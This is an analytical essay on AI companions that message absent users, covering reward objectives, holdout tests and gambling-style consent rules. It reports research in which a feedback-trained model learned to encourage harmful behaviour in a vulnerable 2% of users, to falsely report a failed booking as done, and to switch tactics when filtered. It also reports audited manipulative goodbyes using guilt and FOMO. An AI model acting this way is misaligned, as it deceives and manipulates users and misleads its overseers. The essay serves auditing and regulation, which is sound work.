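OpenAI had used another signal from users for longer. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes a method called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they picked. Early versions that relied heavily on this signal did little better in science or reasoning, but people loved them. One person who worked on the model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Some employees warned that overusing the signal could make the model unsafe.

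After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, but OpenAI remained under pressure to grow. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

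### Learning which users to manipulate

Users noticed the April update within a weekend, partly because it flattered so many of them. Training on approval can also produce harm that most users never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. It is a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model rated its replies, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

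The researchers tried four settings. In one, users discussed a temptation, such as drug use, with a chatbot therapist and rated it well for encouraging them, which the model learned to do within a few rounds. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the other two, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky actions when users asked for advice, and to agree with extreme political views.

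In the result most relevant to companions, the researchers changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background details, such as signs that they were overly dependent on the chatbot, and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

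Companions store this kind of background detail. Suzune's affinity score and Miru's notes on a user's emotional triggers could both help a model learn what each user will respond to.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. They then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to a tactic that is harder to catch, which was to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

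The simulated users are the main weakness of this work. The researchers designed these users' ratings to be exploitable, so the experiments show what training does when some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. The training also looked only one or two turns ahead. The team tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show any clear increase in harm. Similar problems did appear in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

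An auditor using public benchmarks could easily miss such targeting. Detecting it would require testing the model on the kinds of conversations used in training, sorted by type of user, and usually only the developer has those conversations.

### From replies to messages nobody asked for

None of these researchers trained a companion to write to absent users and then examined its messages. Chai's trial, the GPT-4o update, and the experiments by Williams and colleagues all concern replies to people who were already talking. Duolingo and Twitter did test outreach, but for a language course and a social network, and Duolingo's reminders came from a fixed set. The claim that a companion trained on return rate would learn to send guilt-laden messages is therefore an inference.

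A model rewarded when users return after its messages will probably learn to pull them back. Whether someone returns within two hours of a message is a quick, clear signal, and it is easier to learn from than the effect of a single reply in a long chat. The model can also draw on the user's history. If the same model writes both replies and outreach, behaviour learned in one may carry over to the other. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. Meta's guidelines for Project Omni already listed retention as an aim of follow-up messages.

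Other considerations point the other way. A companion might exchange hundreds of messages a week with a user but start only a few conversations, so it has much less outreach to learn from. Notifications are also short, and users can mute them, which would count as a loss under an objective with a long horizon. The risk of being muted would discourage crude nagging more than messages that people find hard to ignore but don't resent enough to mute.

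### What developers say they optimise for

Companion developers have openly stated their objectives. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and wrote that commercial operators often aim for retention as the overall metric. Microsoft's stated goal for XiaoIce was long-term engagement.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". But it also tracks how regularly they come back, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. In another post, OpenAI presented rising use as a sign of growing value, reporting that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month.

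Return rate is reasonable evidence of a product's usefulness as long as the product doesn't message users first. Once it does, return rate is much weaker evidence, because a message can raise it whether or not the visit was worthwhile. An operator that still wants to use return rate to measure usefulness should count only unprompted returns, or estimate how many returns its messages caused and subtract them.

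### Putting a price on regret

The choice of objective can decide which message an operator sends, as an invented example shows. Suppose an operator has 1,000 absent users and can send them nothing, a neutral message or a guilt-laden one. A few days later it asks those who came back whether they regret it. It then scores each option by the number of returns minus a penalty, p, for each regretted return:

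score = returns − p × regretted returns

| Option | Return | Regret it | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 1 | Score at p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 200 | 10 | 195 | 190 | 150 |
| Neutral message | 240 | 19 | 230.5 | 221 | 145 |
| Guilt-laden message | 300 | 90 | 255 | 210 | −150 |

With no penalty, the operator picks guilt because it produces the most returns, 300. A bandit algorithm rewarded each time a user came back would gradually do the same.

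The guilt message produces 60 more returns and 71 more regrets than the neutral message, so the two score equally when 60 = 71p, where p is the penalty per regret, or at a penalty of about 0.85. The neutral message produces 40 more returns and 9 more regrets than silence, so those two score equally when 40 = 9p, or at a penalty of about 4.4. The neutral message scores highest between these two penalties, and silence scores highest above 4.4.

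The guilt-laden message adds more people who regret returning than people who return. If everyone who would answer the neutral message would also answer the guilt-laden one, then guilt makes at least 11 people regret a visit they would otherwise have made without regret.

A penalty of 1 is the easiest to explain, because the score is then the number of returns that people do not regret. An operator that set the penalty at 0.5 could truthfully advertise that it penalises regret, but its companion would still send guilt-inducing messages, so an auditor has to ask for the penalty's value.

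She also has to ask how well the operator measures regret, because missing half the regrets effectively halves the penalty. At p = 1, the guilt message again scores higher than the neutral one if the survey detects less than about 85% of regrets in every group. Real surveys would probably do worse, since people who felt manipulated may have left or may ignore the question. A penalty of 3 would be safer, because the neutral message would score higher whether the survey detected all the regrets or only three in ten.

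Whatever the value of p, the score omits how the message affected people who stayed away, because the operator surveys only those who returned. Of the 1,000 people who received the guilt-laden message, 700 stayed away, and some of them may have felt bad all evening.

### Better targets than return rate

The regret question is one version of a broader measure, considered satisfaction, which asks people later whether they are glad they spent the time. It improves on a thumbs-up pressed during the chat, because users may give a good rating to a reply before its harm becomes apparent. However, attachment affects the answer. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, one user told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with the old model were a measure of success. Someone who feels that way may report no regret, and an outsider can't easily say they are wrong.

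Satisfaction scores also become less trustworthy once a model trains on them. A companion could learn to tell users, just before the survey arrives, how much their visit meant. It would be safer for an operator to keep the survey out of training and use it to compare finished versions of the model.

Long-run wellbeing is closer to what matters, but it changes too slowly to guide individual messages. Irvine and colleagues found even thirty-day retention difficult and expensive to measure, and a change in someone's loneliness could take longer to appear and have many other causes. A bandit that learns from results within hours can't use such a slow measure. Wellbeing is better suited to decisions about whole features, where an operator can follow large groups for months.

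OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it is still a good reason not to count heavy use as a success.

Training by written principles does not use users' reactions. The developer writes rules, such as "do not present the user's absence as hurtful", and a person or another model scores drafts against them. The developer then trains the companion on those scores, so a draft can score well even if the user does not return. A judge who sees each draft separately will not notice that a user has received fifteen mild messages in a week, so the developer has to cap the number of messages in code.

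Other rewards can also outweigh the principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. In its statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Williams and colleagues tried giving their filtering model a written constitution, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In both cases training still rewarded users' approval, so the principles had to counteract that reward. They should work better in a companion whose training doesn't reward it when users return.

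Banning return rate as a target would remove the reward for pulling users back, but the ban would have to cover reward models, notification algorithms and launch decisions. Even then, it would miss labels like Chai's retry label, which raised retention without using any data on who came back. A regulator could hardly forbid every label that improves retention, since good answers improve it too.

The line is easier to draw for outreach alone. A rule could forbid operators from choosing, timing or wording a message to an absent user based on whether it brings people back. Operators could still count returns, and would need to do so to notice, for example, that a new version was bringing people back at three in the morning.

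To check compliance, an auditor would ask for the list of reward signals with their weights, the exact definition of each label, the metrics behind each launch decision, and any objections from staff. The auditor would also ask what counts as a reward for the notification algorithm, and over what period. Duolingo's algorithm is rewarded when the user completes a lesson. If a companion's algorithm is rewarded when the user opens the app, it is maximising return visits, even if the company's published aim is wellbeing.

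## Testing whether outreach draws people back and harms them

An auditor who knows what an operator rewards knows which messages to expect, but she still has to find out how those messages affect users. She needs to test whether a message brings back users who would otherwise have stayed away, and whether those users end up worse off or wish they had not come back.

Outreach can draw people back or harm them without doing both. A check-in may bring back a lonely man who is glad of the company, while a guilt-laden message may upset people without bringing any of them back. An operator can measure returns within days from its own logs if it withholds the message from a random group of users. Measuring harm takes longer and requires asking users about it, including those who stayed away.

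### How companions reply to a goodbye

The best evidence on messages that keep users talking comes from studying messages sent at the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) combined an audit of companion apps with three experiments on about 3,500 US adults. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and in very long conversations it passed half.

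For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates of 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation. Each conversation started afresh, and companions with months of history may reply differently.

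In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The web page then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit, and what participants did after receiving it in the experiment.

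| Tactic | What the reply does | Share in the audit | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Wishes the user a good day | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user may not leave, for example by "grabbing" an arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
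| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

The headline result, a rise of up to 14 times in engagement after goodbye, refers to the number of messages people sent. They sent 3.60 on average when Jessie said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", against 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The multiple is so large partly because people hardly ever wrote again after the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, Jessie's line added just over three short messages and 82 seconds.

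Participants also rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity partly explained why the fear-of-missing-out hook worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a sharp reply and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter after one short chat, because it usually needs an established relationship. They also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people replied politely, some of them reassuring Jessie as they left.

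In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Coercive restraint scored 74 out of 100 and emotional neglect 70, against 46 for a neutral reply. The fear-of-missing-out hook scored 43, although readers recognised it as manipulative. An operator that watched only cancellations and complaints would therefore drop the first two tactics and keep the hook, which had kept people engaged longest.

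### People who are already away

All these results concern people leaving a chat. De Freitas and colleagues did not test messages to people who were already away, so the 14-fold figure can't be used to predict how many absent users a notification would bring back. Their participants also had not chosen to leave, since the web page told them when to say goodbye.

Some of the effect probably carries over to notifications. A hint at untold news fits on a lock screen, and in the experiment it worked after only five minutes' acquaintance. Politeness and anger may matter less, because swiping away a notification is easier than leaving a conversation. Guilt could matter more than it did in the experiment, since many absent users have known their companion for months.

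*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) includes accounts of what real companions send. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman told her companion on Character.AI that she had a boyfriend, and it responded with jealousy and suspicion. It reacted slightly better when she began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". While she was visiting his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with somebody else, and one that read "I could be better."

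She disliked these messages but was still in the relationship at the time of the study. Her account can't show whether the notifications helped keep her there. She was also one of the three participants who shared no chats, so their wording comes from her memory.

Another participant understood that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. She still came to think the companion might need company more than she did, because it could feel alive only while they talked. To someone who believes this, ignoring a notification means neglecting somebody, which could harm her even if she never opens the app.

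In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman tried to break up with an AI character in a chat, and the character wrote that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had created it, modelling it on a mentally ill character from a book. The woman told the researchers that she was now scared to try another AI relationship. A message like that could also arrive as a notification, and an operator that tests only its average messages would probably never see it.

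A study of sixteen people can show that such messages exist, but not how common they are. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had posted about their companions, so their sample probably overrepresents intense relationships.

Field data are scarce. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a deployment of Lita, a companion that starts conversations on Slack, among nine colleagues for about a month. A timer triggered the system every three minutes, and a second model call held back nearly everything it drafted. Lita sent 441 of its 57,038 candidate thoughts. Users replied within an hour to 22.4% of Lita's unprompted messages, compared with 72.6% of its responses to users' messages.

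That gap is unsurprising, because people who have just written are already in a conversation. The messages also didn't necessarily cause all of the 22.4% to return, because some would have written within the hour anyway, and Lita had no comparison group to show how many. The colleagues were also not attached to the companion, which six of the nine described as someone they didn't really know yet.

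In *Initiative Prompt by Design*, a paper for the information-systems conference AMCIS, Wang and Ouyang (2025) proposed an experiment on a chatbot that adds its own prompts after each reply. They predicted that the prompts would reduce loneliness by building attachment, but that people who found them intrusive would benefit less. They also expected the sense of intrusion to vary with how far people feel in control of their lives. The abstract reports no results, and the prompts appear within a conversation, not as notifications. The predictions are still relevant to a test of notifications, because two opposite effects could cancel out in the average and look like no effect.

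No published experiment appears to have randomly withheld an AI companion's notifications from some users and then compared the two groups' well-being. Duolingo and Twitter ran randomised tests of their notifications, but they measured how much people used their services.

### Evidence that companions help

A fair test must allow that outreach may help people. De Freitas also led the best-known study of benefits, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the other person was a stranger, and the companion did better than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The review also cites a six-week study in which students who received a wellness-oriented companion reported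 better wellbeing than students who did not.

Some of the people who might gain most from outreach are isolated and unlikely to start a conversation themselves. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The article mentions no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from the attention participants received or from the passage of time.

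One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a companion paper to Chen and Hiniker's, said her AI partner's nudging had made her considerably more reliable about taking her medication. An AI companion that messaged her unprompted after a missed dose might also do some good. Another participant said his companion had helped him manage stress, after which he stopped both his medication and his therapy. He saw this as an improvement, but a doctor might well consider it a harm. A test based only on whether people said they felt better would miss that possible harm.

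Relief during a chat does not necessarily last. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. Each was assigned to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students felt less negative immediately after each chat with it.

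The human partners had one advantage, because students in that group had met briefly in person beforehand. Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, reports that after the study 33% of students kept talking to their human partner and 14% to the chatbot. An operator that judged satisfaction by return rate would have counted that 14% as satisfied, although the chatbot had not made them less lonely.

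These studies are about conversations, so their findings don't directly apply to outreach. A lonely user who benefits from talking can open the app without being asked. A message makes a difference only for people who would not otherwise have opened it, and they may be too low to reach out, busy, or trying to stop. Whether outreach helps on balance depends on how many people are in each of these groups, which no study of companion use can show.

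### What a month of use does

Several larger trials have followed people for about four weeks. The most useful for thinking about outreach is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), because it separates wanting to talk to a chatbot from liking it.

Researchers changed how strongly a version of Meta's Llama model sought a relationship by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations instead of writing instructions in the prompt. They multiplied the vector by values between −1 and +1 to adjust the model from colder and more formal to warmer and more personal. In one group, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation each.

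In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people's sadness when conversations ended grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the strongest attachment, since the warmest version put people off.

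Kirk and colleagues also found, from individual trends, that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern, which is not a diagnosis, combines rising sadness at the end of conversations with falling ratings, and they tested only for an increase.

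This undermines the argument that a user's return shows an outreach message was welcome. However, the researchers set the timetable, so the trial could measure only what people said they wanted, not whether they would return on their own or in response to a message.

In OpenAI's trial with MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial compared these kinds of use with each other and had no group of non-users.

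*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* describes a French experiment with 12,365 adults. For 28 days, half held personal conversations with chatbots, while a comparison group went about their lives. According to Osmonbekov, the people who talked to chatbots enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. She does not say how large these changes were, and in a sample this size even a very small change can be statistically significant.

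These findings conflict less than they seem to. The encouraging results tend to come from studies that measured effects soon after a chat or compared chatting with activities like watching videos. The two largest trials followed users over several weeks and found either no benefit or slight harm. The six-week student study is an exception, but its companion was built for wellness. An operator can't tell from these results whether a visit prompted by its message will help or harm the user.

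### A holdout test for outreach

An operator could run the missing test with the software it already uses to compare versions of its product. It would need to randomly assign users to at least three groups. A holdout group would get no unsolicited outreach, a second group would get a plain message such as "I'm here if you'd like to talk", and a third would get whatever the companion normally writes. Without the second group, the operator could not distinguish the effect of any contact from the effect of the wording.

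All three groups would still receive account notices and any reminders they had asked for. The test would exclude anyone who has refused messages, because random assignment doesn't justify contacting them.

The operator should assign each user to one condition for the whole test rather than assign each message separately. If a user got a guilt-laden message on Monday and no message on Tuesday, Monday's message could still affect her on Tuesday.

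The trigger should run in every group. When the timer or silence threshold would have triggered a message to someone in the silent group, the program records the time and sends nothing. The operator can then compare people from the first time each of them qualified for a message. WaifuStack claimed that retention tripled without making such a comparison. Later triggers are harder to compare because the first message may have changed when the user is next away.

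Blocking a companion's message, unlike blocking an ordinary notification, can affect later conversations. If the program lets the model write a message and then blocks it, the text may remain in the conversation history. When the user next opens the app, the companion's reply may include a question about why she never answered. The program therefore has to remove the blocked message from the history and from any stored memories, or people in the silent group may still receive the reproach later.

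The operator should measure at least these four outcomes for everyone in the test.

The simplest measure of return is whether the user opens the app within a day of the event that triggers a message. This can mislead, because the message may only bring forward a visit that would have happened later anyway. Counting the days of use over the following month would show whether the message led to more visits or only earlier ones.

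**Regret.** A few days later, the operator asks people who came back whether they wish they had not. The operator has to divide the number of regretted returns by the number of people in the group, including those who stayed away. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users in the silent group return and 20 regret it, while in a message group of the same size 250 return and 25 regret it. The message has produced five more regretted visits per thousand users, along with 45 more that people do not regret. The regret rate among those who returned would not show this increase, because it is 10% in both groups. The operator should also ask the silent group whether they would have liked to hear from their companion, to count the people who wanted a message and did not get one.

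**Sleep.** Activity between midnight and five in the morning is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether an inactive user is asleep or watching television. A weekly question about hours slept would help fill that gap, as would data from a sleep tracker if the user agrees to share it.

The weekly survey measures failed attempts to cut down by recording whether people tried to use the companion less and whether they succeeded. Logs can add some signs, such as a user restarting a cancelled subscription two days later. Counting attempts as well as failures matters because a message that annoys people into trying to quit could increase both failures and successes.

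The operator can measure loneliness and dependence with existing questionnaires. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists those used by OpenAI and MIT, including an eight-question loneliness scale and separate scales for emotional dependence and problematic use. Using the same questionnaires would let the operator compare its results directly with theirs. The operator could also ask users about intrusiveness to test Wang and Ouyang's idea.

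Someone other than the companion should send the survey, preferably by email and from outside the company, because people may not want to tell a companion that they regret the time they spent with it. Paying everyone to respond would help reach people who have left the app. If far fewer people answer in one group than in another, the researchers should report how the result would change if the people who didn't answer had fared badly.

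The test should last at least a month. Kirk and colleagues found that most of the extra appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded over 20 sessions, so a one-week test could cover only the early period, when the appeal is strongest.

The operator already sends these messages to everyone, so the test reduces the number of people who get them. That weakens the ethical objection that the operator would be sending some people messages it suspects may hurt them. Writing new, more manipulative messages to test on lonely people would be much harder to justify. An independent monitor should be able to stop the test early if one group is clearly doing worse.

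### How many users the test needs

To compare two percentages, a standard approximation gives the number of users each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference. If 20% of users would return the next day without a message and 22% would with one, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3316 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 users per group. Three groups would need about 19,500 people.

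The table applies the same standard to other outcomes. Apart from that first example, the figures are guesses to show the scale. The sleep calculation assumes that people's averages have a standard deviation of an hour.

| Outcome | Silent group | Message group | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the next day | 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| Returns the next day | 20% | 21% | 25,600 |
| Returns and regrets it | 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
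| Tries to cut down and fails | 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Average sleep | 7 h | 6 h 55 min | 2,300 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many users. The sample sizes refer to distinct users, so sending ten messages each to 650 users is not equivalent to testing 6,500 users. They also refer to completed surveys, so if only half of those invited respond, the operator has to invite twice the stated number.

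A test sized to detect returns would include too few people to study the rarer harms. With 6,500 users per group, it would miss the rise in failed attempts from 2% to 2.5% about half the time. The operator could then truthfully report that it had found no significant evidence of harm. An auditor should ask for the range of effects consistent with the data. If both groups of 6,500 came out at exactly 2%, the true difference could still be almost half a percentage point, or nearly 5,000 people in a product with a million users.

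Averages can also hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. To detect a rise in returns from 20% to 22% among 2% of users, the operator would need 325,000 people in each arm of the test. It would also need to decide in advance how to identify that 2%, because anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find one that seems to be harmed.

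The largest companion apps have enough users for this test, but a bot like Suzune, which has hundreds of users, does not. With 200 people in each of two groups, it could reliably detect an increase in next-day returns from 20% only if the rate rose to about 32% or more. Small operators could pool their results by running the same test with the same questions. Until they do, a small operator's report that its messages cause no harm is weak evidence, because a test with so few users could easily miss harm.

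## Setting consent, frequency and content limits on messages

Legislators can limit an AI companion's messages before large trials are done. Gambling regulators restricted marketing when most of the evidence against it was still correlational, mainly through rules on consent to receive offers and on what offers may contain.

### Britain's opt-in rule

Since 1 May 2025, most online casinos, bingo sites and bookmakers in Great Britain have needed a customer's active agreement before they send direct marketing. Under provision 5.1.12 of the Gambling Commission's binding code for licence holders, an operator must offer separate choices for each product (betting, casino, bingo) and each channel, all switched off by default. Customers make these choices when they register and can change them later. Operators also had to ask existing customers to confirm their preferences at their first log-in after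 the rule began, unless they had already opted out. An operator that ignores a customer's preferences risks a fine, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

The rule also covers the confirmation screen. An operator may ask customers to confirm their choices, but it must let them proceed with one click and may not encourage them to change their minds, for example by asking whether they are sure they want to miss out on free bets.

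Ordinary British marketing law has a "soft opt-in", which lets a business email its existing customers about similar products unless they object. The law firm Wiggin points out that online gambling operators can no longer rely on it. A rule for AI companions should exclude it too, since the people a companion operator wants to bring back are all existing customers.

A rule for AI companions would need a different list of channels from the Commission's final version, which names only phone calls, emails and text messages. Companions reach people largely through app notifications, so a legislator who copied that list could miss the main channel. The Commission's first draft, which the law firm Harris Hagan reproduces, is a better model because it names app notifications, direct messages on social media, post and "any other direct communication method".

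The final rule left out bingo halls, but two objections about them matter more for AI companions than for bingo. According to the Gambling Commission, respondents feared that the proposal would reduce social contact for elderly and vulnerable customers. They also asked whether staff who chat to customers might be marketing to them, and so need separate consent.

### Limits on bonuses and inducements

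Britain's limits on the offers themselves took effect on 19 January 2026. In one of them, the Gambling Commission capped wagering requirements at ten times the bonus. These requirements set how much a customer must bet before withdrawing any winnings from a bonus. A £10 bonus with a multiple of 50 used to require £500 of bets, and an operator can now require at most £100.

The other limit bans incentives that mix types of gambling, because people who gamble on several products are at greater risk of harm. Rajania (2025) explains the rule for the Commission in *Socially responsible incentives*. "Bet £5 and get 20 free spins" breaks it because the offer leads a sports bettor to casino games. "Bet £5 and get £10 to spend on any product" complies, although the customer may spend the whole £10 on spins. The ban stops operators from steering people between products, but they can keep much of the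 effect by rewording the offer.

The British rules also allow a free daily game that customers can play only by logging on to the app, provided that its gambling prizes are all of one type, so they permit a reward for coming back every day. The code's earlier wording, in the Gambling Commission's *5.1.1*, barred rewards that depended on gambling for a set time or with a set frequency, but the Commission deleted that ban in the 2026 revision. An AI companion's equivalent of the daily game might be a streak counter or a relationship score that rises with each day's visit, and the bonus rules offer no model for limiting these.

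Ireland's legislation goes further. The Law Reform Commission's *Gambling Regulation Act 2024* (2024), a consolidated text of the Act, has sections on offering inducements to gamble (157) and advertising by electronic communication (147). The Act restricts targeted inducements such as VIP treatment and personalised free bets. But the Irish Statute Book's *Gambling Regulation Act 2024 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026), which brought much of the Act into force on 5 February 2026, left out both sections. A further order took effect on 30 June, and Matheson's *Irish gambling regulatory regime* reports that it covered only a fund for social programmes. Ireland is therefore a precedent for the text of a ban on inducements, but there are no results to cite.

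### What happened when bettors opted out

The best evidence that direct marketing changes behaviour comes from Australia. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) recruited people who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving marketing messages. They randomly assigned about 60% of them to opt out of emails, texts, calls and notifications from every bookmaker they used, and to send proof. The others carried on as before. For two weeks in August 2023, both groups reported every two days on their betting and any of ten short-term harms, such as distress about it.

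| Outcome | Kept receiving messages (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Spending over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | −39% |
| Harms per two-day report | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

These figures are differences between group averages. The NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* mistakenly presents them as percentages of people, as if 23% of those who opted out had placed fewer bets, and a legislator could easily repeat the error.

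A serious weakness of the trial is that the analysis excludes 151 of the 247 people assigned to opt out, because they never sent proof that they had done so. That left 96, or 39%. People who collect confirmations from every bookmaker may be better organised than the average bettor, or keener to cut down, and would then have bet less anyway. The two groups still looked similar in age, sex and severity of gambling problems, but 59% of the opt-out group bet on races at least weekly, compared with 70% of the others. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and being asked to opt out may have given them the idea of taking a break. Rockloff and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Messages probably do increase betting, since earlier correlational studies found the same association, but the true effect could be much smaller than these figures.

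The missing 151 had all said they were willing to opt out. Some may have done so without sending proof, but others probably found it too much trouble to contact every operator. This supports turning messages off by default, because a right to opt out protects only the people who use it.

Both groups bet most at weekends, when there was the most sport. The messages seem to have amplified existing habits, so the same number could do more harm at some hours than at others. The number of messages also appears to matter. Betting and harm rose with each additional message in an analysis of 4,020 observations over time in *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (2024), Gambling Research Australia's full report on the project. That analysis was not an experiment, and bookmakers may send more messages to people who are already betting more. Rockloff and colleagues still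 suggest a cap on frequency, along with opt-in consent and limits on wording that creates urgency or social pressure.

The Australian project found that the messages with the greatest risk of harm were direct offers of bonus bets and matched deposits. People at higher risk also seem to respond more to marketing. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a systematic review, describes a large survey of British sports bettors in which those at higher risk of harm were much more likely to say that marketing had prompted unplanned spending.

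*Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder* also reports interviews with people who received gambling marketing. One man described an offer of 3,000 Norwegian kroner to come back, which he expected would lead him to gamble 40,000. Participants who had distanced themselves from gambling now saw messages they had once considered good customer service as manipulative. Consent given during a period of heavy use may therefore not reflect what the person wants later.

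### Whether a problem gambler can consent

An English court case tested whether such consent is legally valid. RTM, a problem gambler whose name the courts withheld, sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming. He argued that between 2017 and 2019 it had sent him targeted marketing without valid consent, and that he had gambled and lost more as a result.

The marketing began in July 2017, three months after RTM activated his account. The company's records showed that his preferences had changed two days earlier, but not what he had done to change them. In 2018 the company asked its customers to consent again. According to its records, RTM ticked every box and chose to "continue with my current preferences". He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the text go away.

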